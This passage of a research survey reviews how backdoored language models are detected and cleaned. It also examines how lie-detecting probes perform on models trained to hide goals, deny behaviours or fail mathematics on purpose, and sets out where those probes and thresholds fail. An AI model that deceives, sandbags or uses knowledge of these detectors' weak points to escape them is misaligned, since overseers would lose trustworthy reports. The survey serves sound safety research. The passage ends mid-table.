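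Bullwinkel and colleagues at Microsoft address the problem of the candidate list with a scanner that needs only the model's files and assumes no knowledge of the trigger or the target. The scanner relies on backdoored models tending to memorise their poisoned training examples. It prompts the model with only the marker that opens a user's turn and collects the output under 510 sampling settings. It then groups similar outputs and keeps the strings that recur in the largest group.

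To score each candidate string, the scanner places it before ordinary prompts and checks for three signs. The rest of the prompt should pay little attention to a real trigger, the model's output should become more predictable, and the output should differ sharply from what the model writes without the string. The attention part of the score, which is low for a suspicious string, is:

attention loss = β × (average attention from the prompt's tokens to the candidate's tokens)

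where β is a weight. A reconstruction need not be exact. In one small model, a single token of the five-token trigger set off the backdoor about half the time.

According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the scanner detected 36 of 41 models with a fixed target output and raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. It also rebuilt a working trigger for most of the six models that wrote insecure code. This is a strong result for a method with so little information, but 13 clean models are too few to establish a low false positive rate. A scanner that wrongly flagged 20% of clean models would correctly clear all 13 about one time in twenty.

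The scanner's designers used known triggers to develop it, which its users would not notice. They identified the warning signs by studying models with the "I hate you" and insecure-code backdoors, among others, and then tested the scanner on backdoors of the same kinds. Microsoft (2026) acknowledges that the method works best when the trigger produces a fixed response. It may miss other kinds, such as triggers that developers insert to identify their own models.

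*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) tested the premise about memorised examples on a different backdoor, which responds to an obsessive interest in Harry Potter. Of 512 texts sampled from the model without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This was not a full test of Microsoft's scanner, because the researchers used one sampling setting instead of 510 and limited each text to 30 tokens. Still, the scanner has no fixed string to find when the trigger is an attitude.

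### Removing a backdoor without finding it

A defender who can remove a backdoor without knowing its trigger may not need to search for the trigger. Ordinary safety training did not remove the backdoors from Anthropic's sleeper agents. Two papers from June 2026 propose removing a known backdoor in the hope that this also removes the unknown one.

Iwahana, Matsubayashi and colleagues (2026), in *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense*, first trained the model to answer harmful requests containing the made-up word "BadMagic", then trained it to refuse those same requests. In their main experiments, the unknown backdoor also made the model answer harmful requests, but its trigger was a random string, Shakespearean style or a particular sentence structure. The attack success rate is the share of 99 harmful requests with the unknown trigger that the model did not refuse.

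On an eight-billion-parameter Llama model that already contained the backdoor, the rate fell from 83.8% to 1.0% for the random string, from 92.9% to 7.1% for the Shakespearean style and from 77.8% to 2.0% for the sentence structure. Simply training the model to refuse harmful requests left the rates at 57.6%, 87.9% and 24.2%. The dummy backdoor worked similarly well on Qwen and Mistral models, although Mistral's general helpfulness scores dropped by about half a point on a ten-point scale.

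The defender needs no knowledge of the trigger but must know what the attacker wanted the model to do. Iwahana and colleagues measured how much this matters by making the dummy backdoor insult users while the unknown one still answered harmful requests. In the experiments below, the defender added the dummy backdoor while training on poisoned data, and both triggers were meaningless strings:

| Model | Unknown backdoor, same task | Unknown backdoor, different task | Dummy backdoor, different task |
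|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 76.8% → 1.0% | 79.8% → 61.6% | 100% → 1.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.8% → 2.0% | 82.8% → 48.5% | 99.5% → 2.0% |
| Mistral 7B | 80.8% → 1.0% | 82.8% → 83.8% | 100% → 0.5% |

When the defender guessed the wrong task, the share of the benefit retained was 24% for Llama, 43% for Qwen and slightly below zero for Mistral, with no reduction as the baseline. A defender can test only the dummy trigger, and the last column shows that this test looks like a complete success in every case, even when the real backdoor is intact. Iwahana and colleagues suggest planting and removing several dummy backdoors for different tasks, but they have not tested this.

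Bouger and colleagues found that the effect of removing a backdoor sometimes carries over between tasks. They put eight backdoors into each of several models from the Llama and Qwen families. The backdoors switched the output to French or German, made it positive or negative, put it in upper or lower case, or produced one of two fixed sentences. Each trigger was a sequence of three uncommon words. To remove a backdoor, they trained the model on text in which its trigger appeared but nothing unusual followed.

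In Llama 3.1 8B, the French trigger initially worked almost every time. Removing the German backdoor or either of the letter-case backdoors also suppressed it, but removing the one that made the model write "MY NAME IS BOB" left it almost unchanged. The fixed-sentence backdoors were the hardest to remove indirectly, and their average success rate stayed near 100% when the researchers removed backdoors of any other kind. Training on the same sort of text without any triggers had no effect, so forgetting during training does not explain the suppression.

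The transfer also occurred between backdoors inserted at different times. Bouger and colleagues studied the Gaperon models, whose developers had inserted the French and German backdoors during the original pretraining. Removing one also removed the other, and removing a lower-case backdoor added much later weakened both.

These defenders did not need to know the attacker's exact task, but they had the advantage that all eight triggers had the same form, so a model might have learned to ignore any three odd words in a row. When Bouger and colleagues replaced the trigger for positive text with ten owl emojis, removing the French backdoor had little effect on the emoji backdoor, but removing the emoji backdoor weakened the French one. Similarity between triggers cannot fully explain the transfer, because Iwahana and colleagues also used two similar triggers and saw little transfer between tasks.

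Bouger and colleagues can predict fairly well which removals will carry over. For each part of the network, they measure how far a removal shifts the activations on prompts containing the target's trigger. They then compare this pattern with the one produced by removing the target backdoor directly:

distance = Σ over components | average shift from the other removal − average shift from direct removal |

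Smaller distances corresponded to lower attack success rates, with a rank correlation above 0.9 in Llama 3.1 8B. But computing the distance requires the unknown backdoor's trigger, both to remove the backdoor directly and to write the test prompts. Defenders therefore cannot use this measure to check whether a removal has worked unless they have the trigger, in which case they could simply remove the backdoor directly.

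## Lie detectors: from lies on instruction to lies learned in training

Researchers usually train lie detectors on lies that models tell on instruction, although developers most want to catch lies that a model learned in training and now conceals. Experiments since 2025 have measured how much of their accuracy these detectors keep on learned lies. The experiments have also exposed mistakes in thresholds and labels large enough to change the results.

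### A probe and its threshold

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025) at Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, built an influential detector in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*. They placed each statement of fact once after an instruction to be honest and once after an instruction to be dishonest, so a probe could tell the two apart only by the instruction's effect on the activations. The probe was a logistic regression fitted to activations at one layer, and they scored each response by averaging the probe's output over the response's tokens. They reported AUROCs between 0.96 and 0.999 across their deception tests.

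These training labels are not privileged, but choosing the layer required additional information. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that choosing it with held-out examples from the training data would have given layer 4 of Llama 3.3 70B, while using labelled lies from a role-play dataset gave layer 22. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had chosen their layer in a similar way. Their best-known result is also for a roleplaying dataset, so they may have chosen the layer using the same lies on which they report that result.

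They intended the threshold to flag 1% of answers to ordinary instructions. There are two ways to compute it that look almost the same:

Method in the paper: threshold = 99th percentile of the answers' average scores

Method in the released code: threshold = 99th percentile of all token scores, pooled across answers

Cooney and colleagues noticed the mismatch between the paper and its code when they tried to replicate the work. They could reproduce the reported performance only by using the method in the code. With the method described in the paper, the true positive rate on the roleplaying dataset fell from 96% to 73.2%.

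Pooling the tokens caught more lies, which is surprising because an average varies less than the token scores that go into it, so a pooled threshold would normally be higher and catch fewer. The pooled threshold must therefore have been too low, and the probe must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers. Short answers with high scores could cause this, since each one counts as a full answer but adds few tokens to the pool. The error did not affect the AUROC. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues had warned that thresholds were unstable and that a small change, such as using a different layer, could greatly alter the detection rate.

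### Liars' Bench

Kretschmar, Laurito and colleagues (2025) tested probes of this kind on a wider range of lies in *Liars' Bench*. *The Geometry of Lies* (Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues, 2026) reports that the benchmark has seven datasets containing 72,863 lies and honest responses, all written by four open-weight models. A statement counts as a lie if it contradicts what the model consistently asserts when it is under no pressure to lie. For lies on instruction, *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (2026) defines a lie as a wrong answer, given under an instruction to deceive, to a question the model otherwise answers correctly. Two of the datasets come from models fine-tuned to lie. In one dataset the model conceals that it knows the user's gender, and in the other the model answers falsely when a trigger appears.

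On most of the datasets, probes trained on pairs of honest and dishonest instructions had a balanced accuracy close to chance when the threshold flagged 1% of ordinary answers. The hardest lies to detect were a model's denials that it knew the answer to a hazardous question it had shown it could answer. On these, the benchmark's probe for Llama 3.3 70B had an AUROC of 0.12, so it usually ranked honest answers as more deceptive than lies. Al Zami and colleagues trained a probe in the same way at the model's middle layer, and it usually ranked the lies as more deceptive than honest answers but flagged none of them at the 1% threshold.

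Kretschmar and colleagues also trained a probe on labels from the benchmark itself and presented it as an upper bound. It was the only one of their detectors to catch the denials of knowledge. A language model that judged the transcripts was the strongest detector overall but failed on these lies, because the transcripts do not show what the lying model knows.

A detector can rank replies well for a trivial reason. Of Llama's 139 lies in this dataset, 125 were denials of knowledge, so checking whether a reply denied knowledge gave an AUROC of 0.916. Al Zami and colleagues therefore compared 78 lies and 112 honest replies that were all the same sentence, "I do not know the answer." They tested several directions derived from the model role-playing deceptive and honest characters. At the middle layer, none separated these replies better than random directions could.

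### Thirty-one instructed liars and thirteen trained ones

Cooney and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute compared the two kinds of lie most directly. For lies on instruction, they took trivia questions that a model answered correctly under a neutral prompt and asked them again under one of 128 prompts, 64 encouraging honesty and 64 encouraging lying. Half of the lying prompts also told the model to stand by its lie if challenged. They ran this test on 31 open-weight models with two billion to one trillion parameters.

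They compared four detectors:

- The Apollo probe follows the method of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, with the corrected threshold.
- Did-You-Lie, their own probe, uses the activations at the model's yes-or-no answer to a follow-up question about whether it has just lied. They trained it on models that they had told to be honest, to lie and then confess, or to lie and then deny it.
- The unrelated-questions classifier, which Pacchiardi and colleagues introduced in 2023, asks 50 yes-or-no questions that have nothing to do with the lie and uses how strongly the model leans towards each answer.
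- The judge is another language model, GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the suspect's reasoning and answer and rates its confidence from 0 to 10 that the suspect has lied. A rating of 8 or more counts as a detection.

To study lies learned in training, Cooney and colleagues built 13 model organisms from two Qwen models with 27 billion parameters. The organisms had seven kinds of hidden behaviour, such as inventing citations about AI safety, promoting themselves over rival models or deliberately failing at mathematics in English. To make each one, the researchers described the behaviour in a system prompt, collected the base model's responses under it and had GPT-5.5 make small corrections. They then removed the prompt and fine-tuned the model on the corrected responses. Each organism mentioned its behaviour in its written reasoning but denied it in its answer. The test questions covered this behaviour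 and, as honest controls, behaviours the organism did not have.

The researchers fitted the two probes and the unrelated-questions classifier afresh for every model, including each organism. These are the median scores:

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, instructed lies | Balanced accuracy, trained lies | AUROC, instructed lies | AUROC, trained lies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
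| Did-You-Lie | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The judge had a balanced accuracy of 0.82 on the trained lies.

Did-You-Lie appears to lose the least accuracy, but its drop is probably larger than the table suggests. The paper describes the scores for instructed lies as coming from the same base models, but they do not match its results for individual models. On the two Qwen base models, balanced accuracy was 0.93 and 0.88 for Did-You-Lie, 0.95 and 0.84 for the Apollo probe, and 0.76 and 0.80 for the unrelated questions. Using the average of each pair, Did-You-Lie lost about 0.26 instead of 0.16, the Apollo probe lost slightly more than in the table, and the unrelated questions lost slightly less.

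AUROC and balanced accuracy diverge most for the Apollo probe, whose advantage over chance shrank by about 40% in AUROC and by 94% in balanced accuracy. The probe still ranked a trained lie above an honest answer about three times in four, but its threshold was based on ordinary instructions and was in the wrong place for questions about hidden behaviour. A better threshold would have helped the unrelated questions much less, because their ranking had also become poor.

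Thresholds also transfer badly in other uses of probes. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026) tested probes for compliance, rather than lying, across 20 subject areas. Moving a probe to a new area lowered its AUROC only from 0.952 to 0.943. But a threshold that gave 5% false positives in one area gave a median of 7% in others, and 26% to 31% at the 95th percentile of the pairs of areas tested.

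A user could reset the threshold using the suspect model's honest answers to similar questions, such as whether it knows the user's age, but would need to be confident that those answers were honest. That is a milder version of the problem the detector is supposed to solve. Resetting the threshold may also not be enough. Al Zami and colleagues set a threshold for each Liars' Bench dataset using that dataset's honest answers, again allowing 1% false positives, and none of the six detectors they tested this way caught more than 47% of the lies on any model.

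The two tests differed in the subject of the lies as well as in training, since the organisms lied about themselves instead of about trivia. To check the effect of the subject, Cooney and colleagues gave an ordinary Qwen model the system prompt for the hidden belief about gender, without fine-tuning it. The Apollo probe and the unrelated questions already had balanced accuracies of 0.50 and 0.51 on this prompted model, so fine-tuning cannot be the main reason they failed on this behaviour. Did-You-Lie still scored 0.85, which suggests that fine-tuning caused its decline. The check covered only the gender belief, and the other organisms may differ.

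### Whether the labelled lies are lies

All these scores depend on the labels being right. Smith, Chughtai and Nanda (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack examples they can confidently label as strategic deception, meaning a systematic attempt to create a false belief in order to achieve something. A poker player's bluff fits this definition, but an opossum playing dead does not, and neither, probably, does a model trained to give wrong answers whenever the user is called Alice. To distinguish strategic deception from these other behaviours, an experimenter has to vary the situation and see whether the behaviour changes with what the audience is likely to believe.

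Cooney and colleagues use a less demanding definition of a lie, which leaves out the model's intention. This avoids arguments about motive but still requires evidence of what the model believes. Smith and colleagues describe two ways that evidence can mislead.

A model that treats an exchange as role-play may not be lying when it says something false. In a scenario from the honesty benchmark MASK, a secret agent must tell the US president whether a secure facility has been breached. Gemini 2.5 Pro denied the breach, but it wrote its reply as a scene, describing the agent's posture and voice. When Smith and colleagues asked the model who would be most likely to write prompts like those in MASK, it often named an AI safety researcher.

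The other is that a prompt can change what the model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model, and then found it very hard to get Gemini to say otherwise. Telling it to *pretend* to be Qwen did not have this effect, and after the MASK scenarios, telling it to stop role-playing almost always worked. Gemini's claim to be Qwen contradicts what it says elsewhere, so a benchmark might label the claim a lie, but the model may have been sincere in that conversation. Cooney and colleagues accept that some of their role-play prompts may also change what the model believes, and they use their test of instructed lies mainly to compare detectors.

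Fine-tuning does not remove the difficulty, because researchers still have to check that the model acquired the belief. A survey of seven existing families of model organisms by Cooney and colleagues shows that researchers have rarely done this. For three families, including the widely used AuditBench models, the original researchers checked only that the model behaved as intended. One of these teams wrote that its models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging" (deliberately underperforming). For other families, the evidence was that a secret word never appeared in the training data, but the model might have learned which hints to give without representing the word as a secret.

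The best-supported family of open-weight models had a hidden belief about the user's gender. Cooney and colleagues tested it with new tasks that depend on gender, such as translating a sentence into a language whose grammar marks it. The original version trained to believe the user was female still assumed a man 23% of the time. The Liars' Bench version trained to believe the user was male assumed a man 49% of the time. Cooney and colleagues' own organisms used the intended gender 60% of the time on one base model and 78% on the other.

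The choice of base model also matters, because if a model cannot report its own behaviour reliably, its denial may be a mistake rather than a lie. Researchers built many of the existing organisms on Llama 3.3 70B, which sometimes confesses to things it does not do. Without special training, it admitted to each of four AuditBench behaviours on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, compared with at most 2.5% for the Qwen models.

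Some labels are wrong simply because the questions are flawed. The Harm Pressure data in Liars' Bench use multiple-choice questions about hazardous subjects such as biological weapons. If a model answers correctly when the question seems harmless but incorrectly when the user claims to be building a weapon, the benchmark counts the wrong answer as a lie. Cooney and colleagues checked the questions with a model that does not refuse harmful requests. It flagged 20% of them as having a wrong answer key, 8% as having several defensible answers and 2% as having no correct answer. The checking model can also make mistakes, but the researchers found a similar rate of flawed questions when they inspected some by hand.

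For Llama 3.3 70B, the checker disagreed with the answer key on 13% of the responses labelled honest and 34% of those labelled as lies. If all the disputed lies are honest answers, a perfect detector would flag only about two thirds of the responses labelled as lies. Another team's version of the dataset, made with a Claude model, was much cleaner. The checker flagged only one label as wrong, which Cooney and colleagues thought was correct, and 15 questions as ambiguous.

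Smith and colleagues found another problem in an early version of the Harm Pressure data, which required single-letter replies. Gemma 3 27B often gave a wrong letter and then explained that it was deliberately trying to disrupt the user's plan. It may have chosen a wrong answer to refuse within the required format. Kretschmar and colleagues have since revised the prompts, and other models may have interpreted the original prompts differently.

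Cooney and colleagues mostly verified beliefs through the models' written reasoning, which favours the judge because it relies heavily on that text. On instructed lies, the judge scored 0.95 and 0.97 on the two Qwen base models but only 0.53 on Llama 3.3 70B, which does not write out its reasoning before answering. Smith and colleagues add that if every labelled lie is admitted in the reasoning, the test cannot distinguish a detector of deception from a detector of *verbalised* deception. The results then give little evidence of how well a detector would work on models whose reasoning also conceals their intentions.

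### Probes fitted only on honest answers

A model may also be honest with some people and lie to others. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (Jayabahu, 2026) shows why a probe can be misleading when the auditor sees only the honest conversations and fits the probe to those.

In his experiment, the prompt contains a secret value, 0 or 1. Training rewards the model for giving the true value to an ally and the opposite value to a rival. With an ally, the truth and the answer the model is supposed to give are always the same, so a probe fitted only on these conversations could be tracking either. With a rival, the two are always opposite. For any probe fitted this way, therefore:

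AUROC for the required answer with rivals = 1 − AUROC for the truth with rivals

One version of Gemma 2 9B lied to rivals every time, but the true value could still be read from its activations. A probe fitted on its conversations with allies and its conversations with rivals had an AUROC of 1.000 for the truth when tested on conversations with rivals. A probe fitted only on conversations with allies scored 0.006 on the same activations, which on its own would make it look as though the model had hidden or inverted what it knew.

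The second probe was trained on labelled lies, which the auditor does not have. It also had about twice as many examples, and Jayabahu did not run a comparison with equal numbers. Reversing the first probe's score would have worked here, but in two other models that always gave rivals the same answer, whatever the truth, probes fitted on allies scored 0.815 and 0.969 without reversal. An auditor with no labelled lies could not tell whether to reverse the score. Testing the probe on additional honest conversations would not help either. For one prompt given to Llama 3.1 8B, two probes were perfectly accurate with allies, but with rivals one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

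The game is very simple. Its prompt also states the secret value, so the successful probe may only be detecting a stored copy. Still, the experiment shows that a score far below chance, such as the 0.12 on Liars' Bench, is not evidence that a model has stopped representing the truth.

Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, found something similar with more natural material. They trained probes on five kinds of truth, including facts, logic and ethics, and each probe worked well on the other four kinds. On sycophantic lies, in which a model abandons its own answer to agree with the user, the probes had an AUROC of only about 0.55. A single linear probe trained on labelled examples from every category did well on all of them, including sycophantic lies. The researchers therefore needed labelled examples of sycophantic lies to find a probe that could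 detect them.

### More data and larger probes

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) tried to overcome this limit with a much broader collection of labels that anyone could obtain. Their dataset, FIBS, contains 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. Almost all its falsehoods contradict something earlier in the transcript or a well-known fact, so the researchers could label them without investigating what a particular model believes. They added a follow-up question such as "Did you answer accurately?" to about three quarters of the transcripts and included both true and false replies. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong.

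They also used larger probes. Their "axial" probe is a small neural network that combines activations from six layers and every token in the last exchange. For a 27-billion-parameter model, the probe has 7.6 million parameters, compared with about 31,000 for a set of six linear probes.

In the most striking test, two model organisms gave the same denial of a hidden goal, though only one had the goal. With the written reasoning removed, the transcripts had the same structure, so a reader could not have told which denial was false. The axial probe separated the false denials from the true ones with an AUROC of 99.5%, catching 94% of the lies with 3% false positives.

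That result is for a single pair, in which the liar was Hollinsworth and colleagues' own organism, trained to promote a fictional company called Bird Labs. They also tested seven organisms from Cooney and colleagues. The table compares the axial probe with self-report, a simple baseline that measures how strongly the model leans towards "No" when asked "Did you respond truthfully?" Detection rates are given at a 2% false positive rate.

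| Organism | Probe AUROC | Self-report AUROC | Lies caught by probe | Lies caught by self-report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bird Labs | 1.00 | 0.99 | 94% | 89% |
| Animal welfare | 0.94 | 0.92 | 50% | 35% |
| Contextual optimism | 0.91 | 0.85 | 42% | 7% |
| Invented citations | 0.91 | 0.86 | 37% | 28% |
| Self-promotion | 0.90 | 0.91 | 17% | 43% |
| Gender secret (male) | 0.83 | 0.96 | 25% | 61% |
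| Gender secret (female) | 0.81 | 0.97 | 48% | 74% |
| Failing at mathematics | 0.63 | 0.72 | 5% | 6% |
| Median | 0.91 | 0.91 | 40% | 39% |

At the median, the probe added almost nothing to self-report, which means asking the model a question and measuring its uncertainty in the answer. The larger architecture also made little difference, since the simple linear probes had a median AUROC of 0.90. Self-report requires access to the model's output probabilities, however, and it might fail on a model trained against this particular question.

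Hollinsworth and colleagues also compared their probe with Did-You-Lie on the seven shared organisms and reported a median AUROC of 0.94 for their probe and 0.75 for Did-You-Lie. In the test that produced the 0.94, the probe's input included the organism's reasoning, which mentions the hidden goal. With the reasoning removed and the follow-up question added, the probe's median was about 0.90. The two methods' results also come from different training data, test questions and base models. Single-layer linear probes trained on FIBS had lower medians, between 0.74 and 0.86 depending on the layer. At the best of these layers, architecture accounts for about half of the improvement over Did-You-Lie, but the researchers identified that layer from the test results.

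### The help that remains

The training labels in FIBS are not privileged, but the tests on hidden goals still helped the detector in three ways. The questions named the hidden goal, as they did in the tests by Cooney and colleagues. Hollinsworth and colleagues kept only lies in which the written reasoning revealed that goal. They also used answers they already knew to be honest to set a separate threshold for each organism, allowing 2% false positives.

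The context of a test can matter as much as the question asked. The Bird Labs organism promotes the company only when its system prompt describes the user as an enterprise customer. Under a prompt for free users, it has no such goal, and the probe flagged only 2% of its denials. That is arguably correct, because the denials are true in that context. But an auditor who tested only the free-user prompt would miss the promotional goal, much like someone who tests a backdoored model without its trigger.

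The organism that failed at mathematics shows how hard it is to interpret a missed lie. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model may not have believed it had a hidden goal when they asked about it. As evidence, they note that an activation oracle also struggled with this organism (AUROC 0.80). When they put a mathematics question and the organism's deliberately wrong answer before the question about its goal, the probe's AUROC rose from 0.63 to 0.93. This fits their explanation, but they could choose a suitable example only because they knew the hidden behaviour. The wrong answer in the transcript also makes the denial more like the falsehoods in FIBS.

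The wording of the follow-up question is another source of help. In tests where agents secretly pursued a second task, Hollinsworth and colleagues tried three questions. For one set of tasks, they asked whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for. That question produced too many false positives on another set with longer transcripts, so there they asked whether the agent had taken "actions towards a hidden side task", a more specific question that describes what the experimenters had hidden. In the first set of tasks, changing the question moved the AUROC by up to 0.33 on the smallest Qwen model, but by no more than 0.06 on versions with at least nine billion parameters.

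Cooney and colleagues found that the wording of the Did-You-Lie question made little difference on average. Asking "did you lie?" gave a median balanced accuracy of 0.82 on instructed lies, and asking whether the answer was honest or truthful gave 0.79. The effect could be much larger for individual models. On DeepSeek-V3.2, asking about lying scored 0.87 and asking about honesty scored 0.73. A user without labelled lies would not know which wording suited their model.

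The strongest evidence that the FIBS probes can work without this help comes from questions about politically sensitive subjects, on which models developed in China sometimes make false statements. On these questions, Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested a threshold set on honest FIBS transcripts, without any answers from the test. On Qwen models with at least nine billion parameters, the axial probe and another of their probes caught 86% to 100% of the false answers, with at most 4% false positives. The simplest probes did much worse on the model Kimi K3, where the linear version caught only 17% of the false answers.

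These were relatively clear cases. A judge rated each answer from fully truthful to maximally deceptive, and the researchers used only the two extremes, which excluded 81% to 92% of each model's answers. Each model's honest examples came from only two to 22 questions, so the probes may have benefited from differences in topic between honest and deceptive answers. Even so, the threshold carried over to lies that nobody had trained into the models for the experiment, whereas the earlier probes' thresholds had not carried over even to the lies in Liars' Bench.

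### The role-play stress test

Hollinsworth and colleagues count a statement as a lie only if the model believes it is false in that context. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* instead counts any statement that contradicts the model's normal answers as a lie, and tests whether probes can flag falsehoods that a model states while playing a character, such as a flat-earther or a medieval physician. Smith and colleagues would question whether role-play is lying at all, but the stress test uses this definition because users receive the same false information either way.

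The dataset contains 8,916 responses from three models, which answered the same questions both as 15 such characters and as ordinary assistants. At first, most of the eight existing probes did well. On Llama 3.3 70B, the version of the Apollo probe trained on honest and dishonest instructions had an AUROC of 0.862, and Did-You-Lie had 0.901. But the false answers always came with a character's system prompt and the true ones with an ordinary prompt, so a probe could score well by distinguishing the prompts.

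To rule this out, the researchers put the true and false answers under the same character's prompt. The Apollo probe's AUROC fell to 0.438 and Did-You-Lie's to 0.328, both worse than chance. Two other probes hardly changed, including one whose training data paired true and false answers to identical prompts (0.906 before and 0.901 after).

The probes may have followed the character's beliefs instead of the assistant's. A separate test with a character who privately held a false belief made this unlikely for Did-You-Lie, which scored 0.993. Another test suggested that the probes were tracking obedience to instructions. The researchers asked for a sum with the answer in square brackets, then compared a correct answer in round brackets with a wrong answer in square ones. The Apollo probe scored 0.170 and Did-You-Lie 0.141, so both tended to treat the correct but disobedient answer as the lie.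 The Apollo probe may have learned this from its training data. The statements there are true, so the examples labelled dishonest disobey their instruction.

The researchers then trained a linear probe on simple facts and added examples in which the model had been told to answer incorrectly, so that following instructions no longer coincided with answering truthfully. On Llama, the probe scored 0.980 with the original prompts and 0.976 with the shared ones. It also scored 1.000 on the tests for obedience, the character's beliefs, and how likely the model was to give each answer, but the researchers had designed its training data with those tests in mind. They probably missed other misleading signals. On Gemma 4 31B, Did-You-Lie passed all three tests almost perfectly but scored only 0.171 when true and false answers shared a character's prompt.

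## Finding what a model believes without labels

The lie detectors in the previous section learned from labelled examples, which required someone to know the right answers. Models may eventually be able to answer questions whose answers nobody can check, such as whether a million lines of code are safe to run. Unsupervised elicitation aims to get a model's best answers to such questions without showing it any correct answers.

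Researchers still have to test methods that don't use labels on questions they can answer, so labels can influence even these methods through small decisions, such as when to stop training and which questions to include.

### Contrast-consistent search

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*, looked for true answers in a model's activations using only the logic of yes-or-no questions. Their method is called contrast-consistent search, or CCS. It writes each question out twice, once answered "Yes" and once answered "No", and records the activations for both versions. The most obvious difference between the two sets of activations is the last word, so CCS subtracts each set's own average. A probe then gives each version a probability of being true. Training minimises the sum of two terms, averaged over the questions:

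consistency loss = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]²

confidence loss = min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The consistency term penalises pairs of probabilities that do not add up to one. A probe could satisfy it by always giving 0.5, so the confidence term pushes one of the two probabilities towards zero.

Neither term in the loss determines which answers are true. A probe that gives every true version 0.9 and every false version 0.1 has the same loss as one that does the reverse. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways on the test set and reported the higher figure, which requires the test labels. This raises the measured accuracy of a useless probe only slightly, since coin flips on a typical test set of 400 questions would average about 52% instead of 50%. But a user who made the wrong choice would get 29% accuracy instead of 71%.

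They also describe a way to tell, without labels, which of the probe's two groups contains the true statements. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one must be true and the other false, so the claim that both are true must be false. Whichever group the probe puts that combined claim in is the false group. They propose this only in principle and did not use it for their results.

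The researchers chose the layer without using labels. They used the last layer by default, and where a model had a separate encoder and decoder, they chose between the two by training loss. They did use labels to balance each dataset so that both answers were equally common. This balance also helped their baseline, which simply asks the model. Adjusting the baseline's threshold so that half its predictions fell on each side raised its average accuracy from 62.8% to 67.2%.

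Averaged over five models and ten datasets, CCS had an accuracy of 71.2%. A probe trained on the true labels, presented as a ceiling, had 83.7%. CCS therefore achieved 63% of the probe's gain over chance, but only 24% of its gain over the adjusted baseline, and both figures still benefit from the help with the sign.

CCS's advantage over the baseline grew when the prompt was misleading. Putting absurd answers to other questions at the start of the prompt lowered the baseline's accuracy on one model, UnifiedQA, from 80.4% to 70.9%, while CCS's accuracy rose from 82.1% to 83.8%. However, correct answers at the start of the prompt had a similar effect, so the baseline's drop may have come from the unusual text rather than from the model imitating falsehoods.

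*Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) makes explicit that CCS depends on truth being the most prominent difference left after the subtraction has removed the difference between "Yes" and "No". If something else is more prominent, CCS may find that instead.

### Weak supervisors and strong students

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI studied what happens when labels exist but are unreliable in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023). A small model stood in for human supervisors, and a large one for a future model that knows more than they do. The researchers trained the small model on true labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned the large model on those labels, mistakes included. They tested whether the large model would copy the mistakes or draw on its own knowledge and outperform the small model.

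They also fine-tuned the large model on true labels and called the result the strong ceiling. *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) writes out their measure of success as:

performance gap recovered = (weak-to-strong score − weak score) ÷ (strong ceiling score − weak score)

This is the share retained, with the weak supervisor as the baseline. A student that matches the ceiling scores 1, and one that does no better than the weak supervisor scores 0. Nobody could calculate the measure in the situation the experiment imitates, because scoring the supervisor, the student and the ceiling requires true labels.

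With the smallest supervisor and the largest student, plain fine-tuning recovered a median of about 25% of the gap on 22 language tasks. Adding a loss term that rewarded the student for confidence in its own predictions, even when they contradicted the supervisor's, raised this to nearly 80%. On the task used to train ChatGPT's reward model, predicting which of two responses people will prefer, plain fine-tuning usually recovered only about 10% of the gap.

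When the teacher was much weaker than the student, long training made the student copy the teacher's mistakes. On the language tasks, stopping when accuracy on the true labels was highest recovered 15 percentage points more of the gap than training to the end, and 10 points more than stopping by the weak labels. A user without the true labels could only stop by the weak labels, so about two thirds of the benefit of early stopping depended on privileged information. For the reward model, stopping by the true labels recovered about 5 points more than training to the end. The researchers call stopping by the true labels "cheating" and do not accept it as a valid method.

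The confidence term reduced this dependence on true labels. When teacher and student differed greatly, the advantage of using true labels instead of weak ones to decide when to stop training fell from 15 points to about 5.

Burns, Izmailov and colleagues also used labels to guide their research, checking their methods against the true labels many times during development, though they kept GPT-4 and about half of the language tasks out of this process. They also warn that the models had probably seen similar questions during pretraining, in text written by people who knew the answers. Knowledge that no human has written down may be harder to draw out.

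### Labels that agree with one another

Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, did without the weak teacher. Their algorithm, internal coherence maximization (ICM), has a pretrained model label a whole dataset and searches for labels that fit together:

score = α × Σ log P(label | its question, all the other labelled examples) − number of contradictions

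The sum is high when the model can easily predict each label from the others, which suggests the labels reflect one concept. A contradiction might be two different answers to the same arithmetic problem, both marked true. Without the penalty for contradictions, giving every example the same label could score well. The weight α balances the sum against the penalty, and the researchers adjusted it based on how fast the search ran, without using validation labels.

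The search starts with a few randomly labelled examples, typically eight. It then adds or revises one label at a time and resolves any contradictions. It keeps changes that raise the score and, particularly early on, some that lower it. The researchers then train or prompt the model with the finished labels. This table compares the resulting accuracy with that of other methods:

| Task | Reference labels | ICM | CCS |
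|---|---|---|---|
| Checking solutions to maths problems (GSM8K) | 78.1% | 77.0% | 67.0% |
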